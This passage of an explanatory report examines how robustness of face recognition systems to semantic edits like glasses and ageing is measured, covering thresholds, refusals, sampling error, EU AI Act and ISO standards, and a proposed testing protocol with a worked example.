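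A threshold that is too low makes it harder to avoid recognition and easier to pass as someone else. The model therefore looks more robust to the first kind of attack and less robust to the second.

Parlayıcı and colleagues suggest reporting the change in match score, which needs no threshold. They tested attacks that add faint noise at six strengths, on both whole photographs and aligned faces. For one attack, success rates on the two kinds of image differed by 2.7 points at the lowest strength, 22.2 in the middle and 5.2 at the highest, while average match scores differed by between 0.028 and 0.037 at every strength. When nearly all attacks fail or nearly all succeed, an effect is hard to see in success rates but still shows in match scores. But as they point out, converting a change in score into a number of errors requires a threshold and a population. A border agency needs the error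 rate, while a researcher comparing two edits learns more from the scores.

### What happens to refused images

Some systems return no answer when they can't find a face. Kang and colleagues sent corrupted LFW images to three commercial services and calculated accuracy both with and without the refused images:

| Service | Refused | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy with refusals as errors |
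|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 35.3% | 94.5% | 64.3% |
| iFLYTEK | 25.7% | 93.3% | 69.7% |
| Tencent | 19.9% | 96.7% | 78.6% |

Aliyun comes second by one measure and last by the other. The 94.5% includes a zero that Kang and colleagues entered for salt-and-pepper noise, although Aliyun refused every image of that type and so has no accuracy on accepted images for it. Over the other 19 corruptions, Aliyun averages 99.2%, compared with 98.1% for Tencent and 93.2% for iFLYTEK. Aliyun could therefore be presented as the best or the worst of the three services.

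Counting every refusal as an error isn't always right either. If the pair shows the same person, a refusal sends a genuine traveller to the manual desk, much as a false non-match would, but if it shows two different people, a refusal keeps an impostor out. Parlayıcı and colleagues count a face that the software can't find as a success for the person who altered the photograph, which makes sense in a study of privacy. OODFace's semantic scores don't have this problem because the services refused none of the images with appearance edits, but a test with face masks or full side views might have it.

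### Rankings and sampling error

One might hope that these choices shift all models up or down together and leave their order intact. They don't. These are the seven models of Shapira and colleagues on the 216 LFW pairs, at the largest budget of each search:

| Model | BoundStyle | DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|
| SwinT | 52.6% | 49.1% |
| MagFace | 52.2% | 28.7% |
| MobileFace | 50.2% | 38.0% |
| ArcFace | 45.0% | 31.5% |
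| LightCNN | 40.5% | 28.7% |
| RepVGG | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| ResNet | 39.5% | 33.8% |

MagFace ranks second under BoundStyle but ties for last under DiffPrivate. RepVGG rises from a tie for fifth under BoundStyle to a tie for second under DiffPrivate.

Some of this movement is chance. For a score p from n pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5 and n = 216, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/216) = 0.067, or about seven percentage points either way. For the 156 VGG-Face pairs, it is about eight points. If we treat two models' scores as independent, the margin for their difference is √2 times as large, or a little over nine points at n = 216.

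By that standard, most of the BoundStyle ranking is noise. The top three models are within 2.4 points of each other, and SwinT's lead over MagFace is a single pair. SwinT's lead of 13 points over ResNet exceeds the margin, but seven models allow 21 comparisons, and the largest of 21 differences will often look large by chance. SwinT's lead of 20 points over MagFace under DiffPrivate is too large to explain that way, and so is the reversal between MagFace and RepVGG. MagFace is 11.7 points ahead under BoundStyle and 9.3 behind under DiffPrivate, a swing of 21 points, compared with a margin of about 13 for such a swing.

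The effects of budget and search effort are also reliable. All seven models lose at least 22 points on LFW between β = 2 and β = 3, and DiffPrivate's effect on ResNet grows by more than 56 points between 10 and 70 steps.

These margins are somewhat too wide, because every model was tested on the same pairs. A paired test such as McNemar's, which Parlayıcı and colleagues use, counts only the pairs on which two models disagree. SwinT accepts about 28 more pairs than ResNet under BoundStyle. If they disagreed on 40 pairs, the split would be 34 to 6, which would almost never happen by chance. If they disagreed on 100, it would be 64 to 36, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 tries. Shapira and colleagues publish a separate interval for each model, so readers can't tell which case applies. Releasing the results for each pair would solve this.

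Larger samples help, but they don't make rankings independent of the budget. Pérez and colleagues varied the number of attacked faces from 1,000 to 20,000 and saw virtually no change in the scores. Yet with the same models, the order changes as the budget grows:

| Model | A quarter of the normal budget | Normal budget | Eight times the normal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.3% | 84.9% | 4.1% |
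| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | 95.4% | 76.9% | 12.6% |
| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | 93.3% | 71.0% | 7.3% |

ArcFace drops from first place to last at eight times the normal budget. At that budget, many of the faces probably show a different person, so ArcFace may rank last because it correctly rejects them as matches.

The order can also depend on how the tester prepares the images. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the evaluation of four privacy methods, the only one designed for aligned faces scored 25.2 points higher. That increase was larger than the spread among the other three, so the published order no longer held.

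### The missing strangers

Because the robust accuracy of Shapira and colleagues counts only same-person pairs, a system that accepted everybody would score 100%. Fixing the threshold at 1% FMR on unedited pairs rules out that extreme case, but it doesn't limit how many strangers the system accepts once someone has edited their photographs. Consider two models with the same FMR on unedited pairs (the numbers are invented):

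| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited strangers accepted | 1% | 1% |
| Edited pairs of the same person accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Edited pairs of strangers accepted | 1% | 12% |

Model B does 15 points better than model A on the usual score, but a bank should prefer model A because model B lets in 12 times as many strangers with edited pictures. If the bank raised model B's threshold until the model accepted only 1% of these strangers, it might well accept fewer genuine customers than model A.

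Models trained with StyleAT could have this problem. The triplet loss partly guards against it, but Shapira and colleagues don't seem to report an FMR on edited pairs, so the size of the real improvement is uncertain.

OODFace includes strangers, but its single accuracy figure mixes the two kinds of error. LFW has 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs, so an accuracy of 97% means 180 errors. If all of them are missed matches, the FNMR is 6% and the FMR is zero. If all are false matches, the rates are reversed and the system is useless for a bank. On the low-resolution portraits of Pangelinan and colleagues, the system with the fixed threshold missed nearly everyone in the gallery but still had an accuracy of about 50%, because it correctly rejected everyone who wasn't in it.

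The gallery test of Pérez and colleagues does detect confusion between people, but all 5,000 people are in the gallery, so the test can't show how often the system would match an edited face to somebody when the person isn't there. This may be the most serious error in a police search, since any name the system returns would then belong to an innocent person.

Measuring the FMR on edited faces takes two tests. For ordinary changes, testers apply the same edits to pairs of strangers and count how many pairs the system accepts. For fraud, they reverse the search so that it raises, rather than lowers, the match score between a stranger's edited photograph and the customer's. The second test brings back the dispute over identity, because with a large enough budget the search will turn the stranger into the customer, and accepting the result is then not an error. People would have to judge these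 pairs too.

LFW and similar sets are too small to measure very low false match rates, and even in a much larger set the number of comparisons can be misleading. The public test set IJB-C has 15.6 million comparisons between different people, but the same people appear in many of them, so the comparisons aren't independent. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes three conventions for counting the independent ones, which give 15.6 million, 6.2 million and 3,531, and its own estimate differs from all three. It concludes that IJB-C can be used to measure a false match rate of one in 100,000 by common practice, or one in 10,000 by the stricter rules of biometric standards, but not one in a million.

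## Why no institution has fixed a protocol

Many of the choices that make one laboratory's score differ from another's have no correct answer. Nobody can prove that a search should run for 30 steps rather than 50, or that a gallery should hold 100,000 people. Laboratories only need to use the same numbers. A government agency, a standards committee or the organizers of a popular leaderboard could choose them, but none has done so for semantic edits.

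### Three communities with different questions

| Researchers | Their question | Usual measure | Where they mostly publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Can someone force an error? | Attack success rate | Machine learning and security conferences |
| Computer vision | Which model copes best on average? | Accuracy on a public test set | Vision conferences |
| Biometric testing | How often will a system in use be wrong? | FNMR at a fixed FMR | Government reports, ISO standards, biometrics conferences |

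Suppose a tool edits Anna's photograph to add glasses and make her look ten years older, and a face recognition system no longer matches it to her passport. A security researcher counts this as a successful attack, and the designer of a vision benchmark counts it as one error among thousands. A biometric tester would usually leave the edited picture out of the test because it did not come directly from a camera.

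Researchers in one community can also overlook tests from another. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reviews five earlier frameworks for testing the robustness of face recognition. The five include FACESEC and NIST's evaluation, which Tremoço and colleagues say does not explicitly address adversarial attacks. The review omits the tests by Pérez and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues.

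### How image classification got a common test

Research on pixel noise once had a similar problem. People who proposed a new defence also chose the search that tested it, and other researchers often broke the defence later with a better search. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four searches with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are improved versions of PGD, one is FAB, and the last, Square Attack, needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. They ran it on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points.

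RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started the same year, uses AutoAttack at fixed limits. Its best-known ranking uses the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten categories, and allows each pixel to change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. RobustBench accepts only models on which the searches work reliably, which excludes, for example, models that add randomness to their answers.

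This was possible for several reasons. Researchers had already settled on a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A picture of a dog with faint noise still shows a dog, so nobody needed a panel to confirm it. Many research groups published their trained models, including gradients, and the searches took little compute because the images were small.

Semantic tests of face recognition lack most of these conditions. They also depend on an image generator, and a budget set for one generator can't be converted to another. A committee that fixed a budget for StyleGAN in 2019 would have had to set a new one for each later generator.

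One also cannot simply move AutoAttack's searches into latent space. FAB, one of them, did much worse than plain PGD when Pérez and colleagues tried it there.

### The 2025 face recognition challenge

The closest thing to a common exercise for faces was a competition that Tremoço and colleagues organised at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). Teams had to detect manipulated photographs in one track and recognise the person despite the manipulation in the other. The organisers built the hidden test set from 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 pairs of strangers, with good-quality images similar to visa photographs. They made 44,000 manipulated images meant to prevent a match and 220,000 meant to cause a false one.

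None of the manipulations was a semantic edit. Two added noise calculated from a public ArcFace model, one corrupted the pixel values directly, and one drew a grid of black lines over the face. The winner of the recognition track blurred each picture before passing it to a FaceNet model, a defence that would not work against an added pair of glasses.

The ranking used a robustness score:

robustness score = (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR)

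The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. ASR is the share of attacks that succeed. For the winner, this gives (1 − 0.259) × (1 − 0.308) = 0.51.

The score can reward a bad model. On the images with black grids, the highest recognition score was 0.26, from a system that had an EER of 39% on unmanipulated photographs, where random guessing would give 50%. The overall winner had an EER of 4% on those photographs but scored only 0.22 on the grids. Random guessing would have let half the attacks succeed and still scored 0.25.

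The results also don't isolate the effect of the defences, because the teams started from very different models. Tremoço and colleagues write that every model was trained only on the data they supplied, yet they describe the winner's FaceNet as pretrained on CASIA-WebFace.

Ten groups or individuals asked for the competition's data, and five teams appear in the results. By comparison, NIST's 1:1 table lists 451 developers. A biometrics conference that runs such a competition can't oblige companies to enter.

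### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The European Union can require companies to test their systems. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Systems that only verify a claimed identity, as face unlock on a phone does, are excluded from that category.

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and companies must declare each system's accuracy and how they measured it. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, but not to produce any. The article does not define a semantic edit, a budget or a check that an edited face still shows the same person. A company selling a system built on ArcFace could cite either 96.8% or 45.0% as its robustness,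 and the article gives no basis for preferring one.

It also splits the subject in two. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the system. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples. A failure caused by Anna's new glasses seems to belong under paragraph 4, but if a fraudster edits the same glasses into her photograph, the failure belongs under paragraph 5.

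In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to reconcile the law's terms with those of machine learning research. They offer their analysis as a basis for the standards and benchmarks that are still missing.

### The delayed European standards

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure to speed up the work.

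The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules themselves. The Council gave its final approval to the changes in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The requirements for remote biometric identification and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, no company has to meet Article 15. By October, CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

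One of the drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18281* (2026), concerns computer vision. It has 39 entries for evaluation measures, from pixel accuracy to the tracking of moving objects, and sets out which of them suit which task. Its contents list does not include face recognition, FMR or FNMR. The closest task is "image similarity". According to the draft, its measures do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in all conditions, and robustness is left to another document, prEN 18229-2. Publication is planned for March 2027, according to the CEN-CENELEC catalogue.

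That other document seems to be changing. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists prEN 18229-2 as a joint draft on accuracy and robustness. But another DIN entry lists robustness as a separate part 5, on which work began on 4 August 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, part 4 covers accuracy and its scope is "not specific to any particular sector". If the part on robustness is equally general, it won't specify how far a tester may turn or age a face.

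Another standard may cover deliberate attacks, since CEN-CENELEC has a separate draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026). Testers might then have to follow different documents for the same pair of glasses, depending on whether an attacker added them.

### Neighbouring ISO standards

Several international standards cover part of the problem, besides ISO/IEC 19795-1 on biometric testing in general.

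ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives background on existing methods, according to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties, according to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Neither scope mentions semantic edits, budgets or identity checks. A tester who followed part 2 would still have to decide which edits the proof should cover, and very few such proofs exist for faces.

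ISO/IEC 29794-5 covers the quality of face images. It assesses several of the same attributes as semantic tests, such as head pose, closed eyes and an open mouth, but it rates unedited photographs, so it needs no budget or identity check. ISO/IEC JTC1 SC37 WG3, the ISO working group on the subject, describes a quality score as a measure of how useful a picture is for recognition, alongside other measures that can tell the person or operator what to correct. Such a score is mainly a tool for deciding whether to take another photograph. It is a poor substitute for a robustness test because, as Singal reported, pictures with low scores often match anyway.

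ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) covers differences between demographic groups. Testers report the FMR and FNMR for each group, but the standard prescribes no single measure of fairness, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) adds that the standard recommends one threshold for all groups, and notes that choosing the best threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it is. These summaries mention no semantic edits, budgets or identity checks either. A similar rule would help semantic tests, where some researchers choose a new threshold for each set of images.

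### Fairness metrics disagree too

The makers of ISO/IEC 19795-10 had good reason not to choose a single fairness metric. Suppose two systems have the following FNMRs (the numbers are invented):

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4.0 |
| System B | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 point | 1.5 |

System A is fairer when measured by the difference, and system B is fairer when measured by the ratio. Both calculations are correct. The difference shows how many more people a system turns away in group 2 than in group 1, and the ratio shows how many times as likely a person in group 2 is to be turned away as a person in group 1.

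Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* summarises a comparison of 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions. Fime, a company that tests payment and identity products, carried out the research with academic partners. It found that the metrics can lead to different conclusions and that the right choice depends on the type of bias one wants to detect. Sanon (2026) writes in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* that the research shows why no single metric is reliable.

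*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on much weaker evidence. Alsayed sorted the people in LFW into four groups by the first letter of their names and calculated an index of how much the metrics disagree, where 0 means perfect agreement. For FaceNet the index was between 1.10 and 1.14, which Alsayed calls substantial. But in the paper's published group results, the four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. The published formula still gives 0.91 for those results, because it counts the fact that accuracy rises as error rates fall as disagreement. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate lowers the index to 0.02, so much of the reported disagreement may come from the formula.

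Fairness testing is further along than semantic testing. Its researchers have a standard for measuring the error rates of different groups, though they disagree about how to combine those rates into one number. Semantic testers have not yet agreed on a set of error rates.

### Consent and withdrawn photographs

A semantic test needs more data about each person than an ordinary test, ideally several photographs taken years apart, with a record of glasses, makeup and expression in each. EU data protection law specially protects biometric data that identify a person, and using them generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as an exemption for research. In Illinois, companies need written consent to collect a scan of someone's face, and people can sue companies that don't get it.

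Consent also conflicts with keeping a test set fixed, because people can withdraw it. If 50 of them do, the publisher has to delete their photographs, and scores from before and after the deletion then come from different tests. Generated faces avoid this problem, but it is again unclear whose face the edited image shows.

Many older datasets were made without asking the people in the photographs. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, collected from the web. It withdrew the dataset in 2019, but copies and cleaned-up versions are still in use. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues took their training pairs for StyleAT from one of them, MS-Celeb-1M-v1c. A standards body could hardly tell laboratories to download a withdrawn dataset. But if it excluded every model trained on MS-Celeb-1M, it would lose many of the published models that people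 want to compare.

A fair test also depends on which photographs the model was trained on. Shapira and colleagues removed test photographs that looked too similar to any training photograph, using a threshold at which one of their models would wrongly match one pair of strangers in 10,000. Outsiders cannot run this check on a commercial model whose training photographs are secret.

### Closed models and the cost of searching

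Companies have little reason to help with a worst-case test. A high place in NIST's ranking is good publicity, whereas a worst-case score would make most models look worse. Companies also keep their models' gradients secret, and many worst-case searches need them. The IJCB challenge avoided this problem by using attacks built on a public model, but a system may then do well only because it differs from that model.

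Academic researchers can usually publish a new attack or defence more easily than a repeat of somebody else's test, so new papers tend to introduce new protocols.

Limits on computing time keep academic tests small. Shapira and colleagues say they used only 372 pairs because running all their attack settings took about one day of processor time per model. They note that earlier studies of semantic attacks were of similar size.

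A government agency could afford much more. BoundStyle takes 8.3 seconds per image, so searching 15,000 pairs at one distance limit would take about 35 hours per model. Testing one algorithm from each of the 451 developers in NIST's table would take about 650 days on a single graphics processor, or less than a week on 100. The agency would also have to invert the photographs and pay people to judge the edited faces. Getting 451 developers to hand over models that allow a gradient search would be harder than paying for the processor time.

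## What a shared standard would have to specify

Standard rules exist for testing face recognition products, though not for semantic edits. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logging in without passwords, sets out its certification rules in *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). At the highest certification level for devices such as phones, a laboratory must recruit at least 245 volunteers and show that the system rejects fewer than 5% of genuine users and accepts fewer than one stranger in 10,000. The rules also cover refusals, thresholds and statistics, so two laboratories that follow them have little room to differ.

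But these rules barely cover changes in appearance. Volunteers are allowed to complete the whole test in one visit, so it can't measure the effect of ageing. Laboratories also may not have to test environments that only make the system reject more genuine users.

A semantic standard would have to settle 13 items:

| Item | What the standard must fix | What the user may choose | Who would object |
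|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and threat | Ordinary changes or deliberate attacks, and which error counts | The application | Biometric testers, who usually leave attacks out |
| Attributes | A core list, such as glasses, age, pose, expression and makeup | Additions to the list | Designers of free searches, because a list can miss surprises |
| Size of each change | Degrees, years, share of the face covered | Levels beyond the core ones | Researchers who prove certificates in code space |
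| Images and editing tool | Real people with at least two photographs each; a named version of the tool | Any tool that passes the checks | Researchers who test on generated faces |
| Identity check | Size of the panel, wording of the question, rule for accepting a face | Extra judges, such as forensic examiners | Anyone running a search, which makes new images for every model |
| Null edit | A result for unchanged images that went through the tool | Nothing | Testers on real photographs, who have no use for it |
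| Threshold and gallery | One threshold for all conditions; set gallery sizes for 1:N tests | The FMR that suits the use | Researchers who rank faces without a threshold |
| Search effort | A stopping rule and a reference search | A stronger search | Companies that keep their gradients secret |
| Refusals | How to count them for genuine users and for strangers | Number of attempts | Vendors whose systems reject many pictures |
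| False matches | The same edits on pairs of strangers | A search for false matches | Researchers who test only same-person pairs |
| Sample size | Minimum numbers and a method for intervals | Larger samples | Anyone running a slow search |
| Demographic groups | Both error rates for each group at one threshold | Further groups | Laboratories with small collections |
| Renewal | A schedule and an overlap between old and new images | Nothing | Academics who want every image public |

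### Purpose and attributes

ISO/IEC 19795-1 does not cover deliberate attempts to subvert a system (ISO/IEC, 2021). The FIDO Alliance tests such attacks separately and warns that its ordinary false acceptance rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. A semantic standard also needs a separate part on attacks, which must state what the attacker can do. Shapira and colleagues assume that the attacker edits a digital picture and submits it electronically. That assumption fits a bank that opens accounts online, but not an airport gate that takes its own photographs.

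The SeFaR framework offers a useful format for the list of attributes. Mozumder and colleagues arrange features in trees, with broad features at the root and narrow ones on the branches. In their driving example, the vehicle ahead branches into type and colour, and colour into particular colours. A tree for faces might start with eyewear, divide it into clear glasses and sunglasses, and divide clear glasses by frame thickness. The standard would fix the upper branches, and users could add lower ones.

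This format also partly answers the objection that a list misses unexpected causes of failure. In the driving tests, software that answers questions about images searched the failures for common features and identified teal vehicles as a cause, although nobody had put teal on the list. A standard could require a similar review of failed faces and add any new causes to the next edition.

### Degrees, years and share of the face

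A limit in latent distance is meaningful only within one generator, so the standard should state limits in units anyone can measure on the finished image. Zhang and Sun already do this for some changes in their RobFace test suite. They limit glasses to 5% or 7% of the image and pose to 45 degrees, and suggest a separate score for each type of change at each limit.

A standard would do better to measure glasses by the share of the face they cover than by the share of the image, which depends on how the tester crops the picture. If the face fills half the image, glasses that cover 5% of the image cover 10% of the face.

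Aging is harder to measure, because ten years change an eight-year-old's face far more than a 35-year-old's, and two 35-year-olds may age very differently. The standard would have to state the starting age and define "ten years older" using real photographs, so that the edited faces look as old, on average, as photographs of similar people taken ten years after that age.

Expression and makeup have no natural unit. The standard could list fixed types, such as a closed-mouth smile, or specify a measurement, such as how far the corners of the mouth move relative to the distance between the eyes.

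A tester could still use a generator to produce faces at many latent distances, then measure how far each head had turned with separate software and keep the faces between, say, 25 and 35 degrees. Results from StyleGAN and a diffusion model would then be roughly comparable, and the same limits would still apply after both generators had been replaced.

Certificates don't fit this scheme easily. A proof that covers every code within a certain distance doesn't provide a guarantee in degrees unless someone also shows how far the generator can turn a head within that distance.

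The standard must also specify which changes to test together. Five attributes, each changed at one level, give five single changes and ten pairs, or 15 conditions. Triples would add ten more.

### Tools, thresholds and refusals

The standard could admit any editing tool that passes two checks. The null edit should raise the false non-match rate by no more than, say, one percentage point, and the panel should reject edited pairs no more often than real pairs with the same change. Testing with two admitted tools would show how much the results depend on the choice of tool.

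A semantic standard could copy the FIDO Alliance's rule for the threshold. The vendor chooses it, and the laboratory then keeps it the same for genuine users, strangers and attacks.

Its rule on refusals is also sensible. The laboratory counts a rejection if every attempt by a genuine user fails to produce a usable picture. It doesn't count an error if an attacker gets no usable picture accepted, because the system may have refused the picture to stop the attack.

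Shapira and colleagues discuss detectors that flag synthetic or edited pictures. A commercial product with such a detector might reject every edited face in the test, yet accept the same person wearing real glasses. The standard should therefore require testers to switch the detector off when they measure ordinary changes and on when they measure attacks. Shapira and colleagues add that rejecting every flagged picture would turn away honest users who had only applied a beauty filter.

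The standard would need a rule for when to stop the search. The tester could double the number of steps until two doublings in a row each lower the score by less than one point, and then do the same with the number of starting points. A public reference search would set a minimum search strength, so that nobody could report a good score from a weak search. For closed models, the tester would have to use edits made for several public models and label the score as a transfer result.

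### How many people the test needs

For an FNMR of about p, the number of same-person pairs needed for a 95% margin of m is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.05 and m = 0.01, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or 1,825 pairs. They should come from 1,825 different people, because two pairs of the same person tend to fail together.

False matches are so rare that a test may record none. If the true false match rate (FMR) is p, the chance of no errors in N independent comparisons is (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance falls to 5% when N is about 3/p, a result called the rule of 3. To support an FMR below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs at least 30,000 independent comparisons between different people, with no errors. According to DIN's contents list, ISO/IEC 19795-1 has this rule in an annex next to the rule of 30.

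Microsoft's *Windows Hello biometric requirements* calculate the number of comparisons differently, dividing 1 by the FMR and then by the accepted chance of being wrong. For an FMR of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, that gives 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 comparisons, nearly seven times as many.

Whether the comparisons are independent matters even more than the formula. The FIDO Alliance compares each of its 245 volunteers with all the others, which gives 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 comparisons. These are not independent, because each volunteer takes part in 244 of them, and one person with a common type of face could cause several false matches. If each person could appear only once, 30,000 comparisons would require 60,000 people.

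Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, worked out how shared people affect the uncertainty. With one photograph for each of G people, and every possible pair compared, their formula for the variance of the measured FMR amounts to

variance = (variance if independent) × (1 + 2(G − 2)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two comparisons that share a person. Suppose ρ is only 0.01. With 245 people the variance is then 5.9 times as large, and the 29,890 comparisons are worth about 5,100 independent ones. If the test produces no errors at all, the results can't reveal what ρ is.

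In simulations with 50 people and five images each, Fogliato and colleagues showed that intervals ignoring this dependence are too narrow. Such intervals can make one of two equally accurate algorithms look worse. They recommend Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions near zero, with the variance adjusted for people shared between comparisons. They advise against two methods that repeatedly redraw the sample. One of these closely resembles the procedure in the FIDO rules, so a semantic standard shouldn't copy that procedure without checking it.

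Small laboratories might prefer to estimate false match rates from small samples by extrapolating with extreme-value statistics, as described in ISO/IEC 5152 (ISO/IEC, 2024). Someone would first have to check that the extrapolation still works when the strangers' photographs are edited.

Reporting results by demographic group multiplies the number of people a test needs. FIDO has an optional test in which the false rejection rate must stay below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. The groups may have little more than 50 people each, which is enough to catch a large problem but not to measure a rate. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point takes 1,825 people per group, or 5,475 for the three skin-tone groups. The FIDO test also leaves out false acceptances, which a semantic standard should include.

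### Renewing the images

The standard could require a public practice set and a secret scoring set that is replaced every year. Photographs of new people would be safer than the new random seed that Zhang and Sun propose, which draws on the same pool of images. At each replacement, the laboratory should run a dozen models on both the old and new scoring sets, so that readers can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse model.

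Preparing new images every year would take little computing time. Shapira and colleagues needed about nine days on one graphics processor to find codes for their 52,269 training pairs and tune the generator to them. At that rate, 1,825 pairs would take under eight hours. Finding the people and paying the panel would cost far more than the computing.

### A worked example: glasses and ten years of ageing

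Suppose a border agency wants to know how often a gate will reject travellers who have aged ten years since their passport photo and now wear glasses. It tests one model in 1:1 verification. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Purpose.** The test covers ordinary changes only, with one attempt per person and any detector of edited images switched off.
2. **Threshold.** The agency wants an FMR below one in 10,000. A model with exactly that rate would get through 30,000 comparisons without an error only 5% of the time, so the vendor chooses a stricter threshold, meant to give one in 100,000. The chance of no error is then 74%.
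3. **Same-person pairs.** The laboratory finds 2,000 adults, aged 30 to 50 in 2016, with two portraits from different days that year, both without glasses. One portrait serves as the reference. In 2026, 540 of these people return, and the laboratory photographs them with and without glasses.
4. **Pairs of strangers.** Another 60,000 people form 30,000 pairs, with nobody used twice.
5. **Edits.** The tool makes four versions of the second portrait: a null edit, one with glasses covering 10% of the face, one aged ten years, and one with both changes. The laboratory adjusts the ageing until viewers judge the edited faces to be as old, on average, as the returning volunteers. One photograph in each pair of strangers gets the same four versions.
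6. **Identity check.** Nine people rate every same-person pair. The panel accepts all versions for 1,850 of the 2,000 people, including 500 of the 540 who returned.
7. **Counting.** The laboratory runs every comparison at the same threshold and counts a refused picture of a genuine traveller as a miss.

The report would contain a table like this:

| Photograph compared with the 2016 reference | Missed | FNMR (95% interval) | False matches in 30,000 |
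|---|---|---|---|
| Second portrait, unedited | 19 of 1,850 | 1.0% (0.7–1.6) | 0 |
| Null edit | 37 of 1,850 | 2.0% (1.5–2.7) | 0 |
| Glasses added | 65 of 1,850 | 3.5% (2.8–4.5) | 0 |
| Aged ten years | 56 of 1,850 | 3.0% (2.3–3.9) | 0 |
| Aged ten years, glasses added | 93 of 1,850 | 5.0% (4.1–6.1) | 2 |
| Real photograph from 2026 | 11 of 500 | 2.2% (1.2–3.9) | Not tested |
| Real photograph from 2026, with glasses | 24 of 500 | 4.8% (3.2–7.0) | Not tested |

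The tool itself lowers the score by one point, the difference between the first two rows. Compared with the null edit, glasses lower it by a further 1.5 points and ageing by 1.0. Because the same people appear in the rows being compared, the laboratory can narrow the margin of error by counting only the pairs whose result changed. If 40 people fail only with glasses and 12 fail only in the null edit, the drop from glasses is 1.5 points, give or take 0.8.

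The results from the real photographs support those from the edited ones. Putting on glasses adds 2.6 points for the volunteers who returned and 2.0 for the artificially aged faces. The 0.6-point difference is well within the margin of error for 500 people.

The combined condition produced two false matches in 30,000 comparisons. That is a rate of one in 15,000, but the upper 95% limit on the FMR is about one in 4,800. The agency therefore can't claim a rate below one in 10,000 for travellers who have aged and wear glasses, even though the unedited photographs passed.

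The report should also give the result for all 2,000 people. If the model missed 47 of the 150 whom the panel excluded, the combined FNMR would rise from 5.0% to 7.0%. Some of the 150 are probably genuine matches that people find difficult, so the true figure is likely between the two. Splitting the 1,850 into three equal groups by skin tone would leave each group with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, too wide to detect a difference of one point.

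If the agency also worried about deliberate attacks, it could search over 20 frames and any amount of ageing up to ten years. If the search found a failing picture for, say, 11% of the people, that figure would belong in a separate table.

### One standard or linked tests

The best argument for a single test is that people will use only one number. If a standard produces three scores, each company will advertise its highest, and a buyer who isn't a statistician will be no better off than today. Research on pixel noise also advanced once most people reported the same measure of robust accuracy on the same images.

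A shared standard would need more than one kind of test. Real photographs have to be the reference for the other tests, because only they show real changes to people whose identity is on record. Testers can use edited faces to cover rare combinations and to isolate one change at a time, and they can use a search to look for failures that an attacker would exploit.

FIDO's certification shows that a standard can combine several tests without becoming vague. A product has to pass one test with genuine users and strangers and another with attackers. Each test has its own limit, and the FIDO Alliance doesn't average the results. The product must run at the same threshold in both tests, so a vendor can't make it lenient in one and strict in the other.

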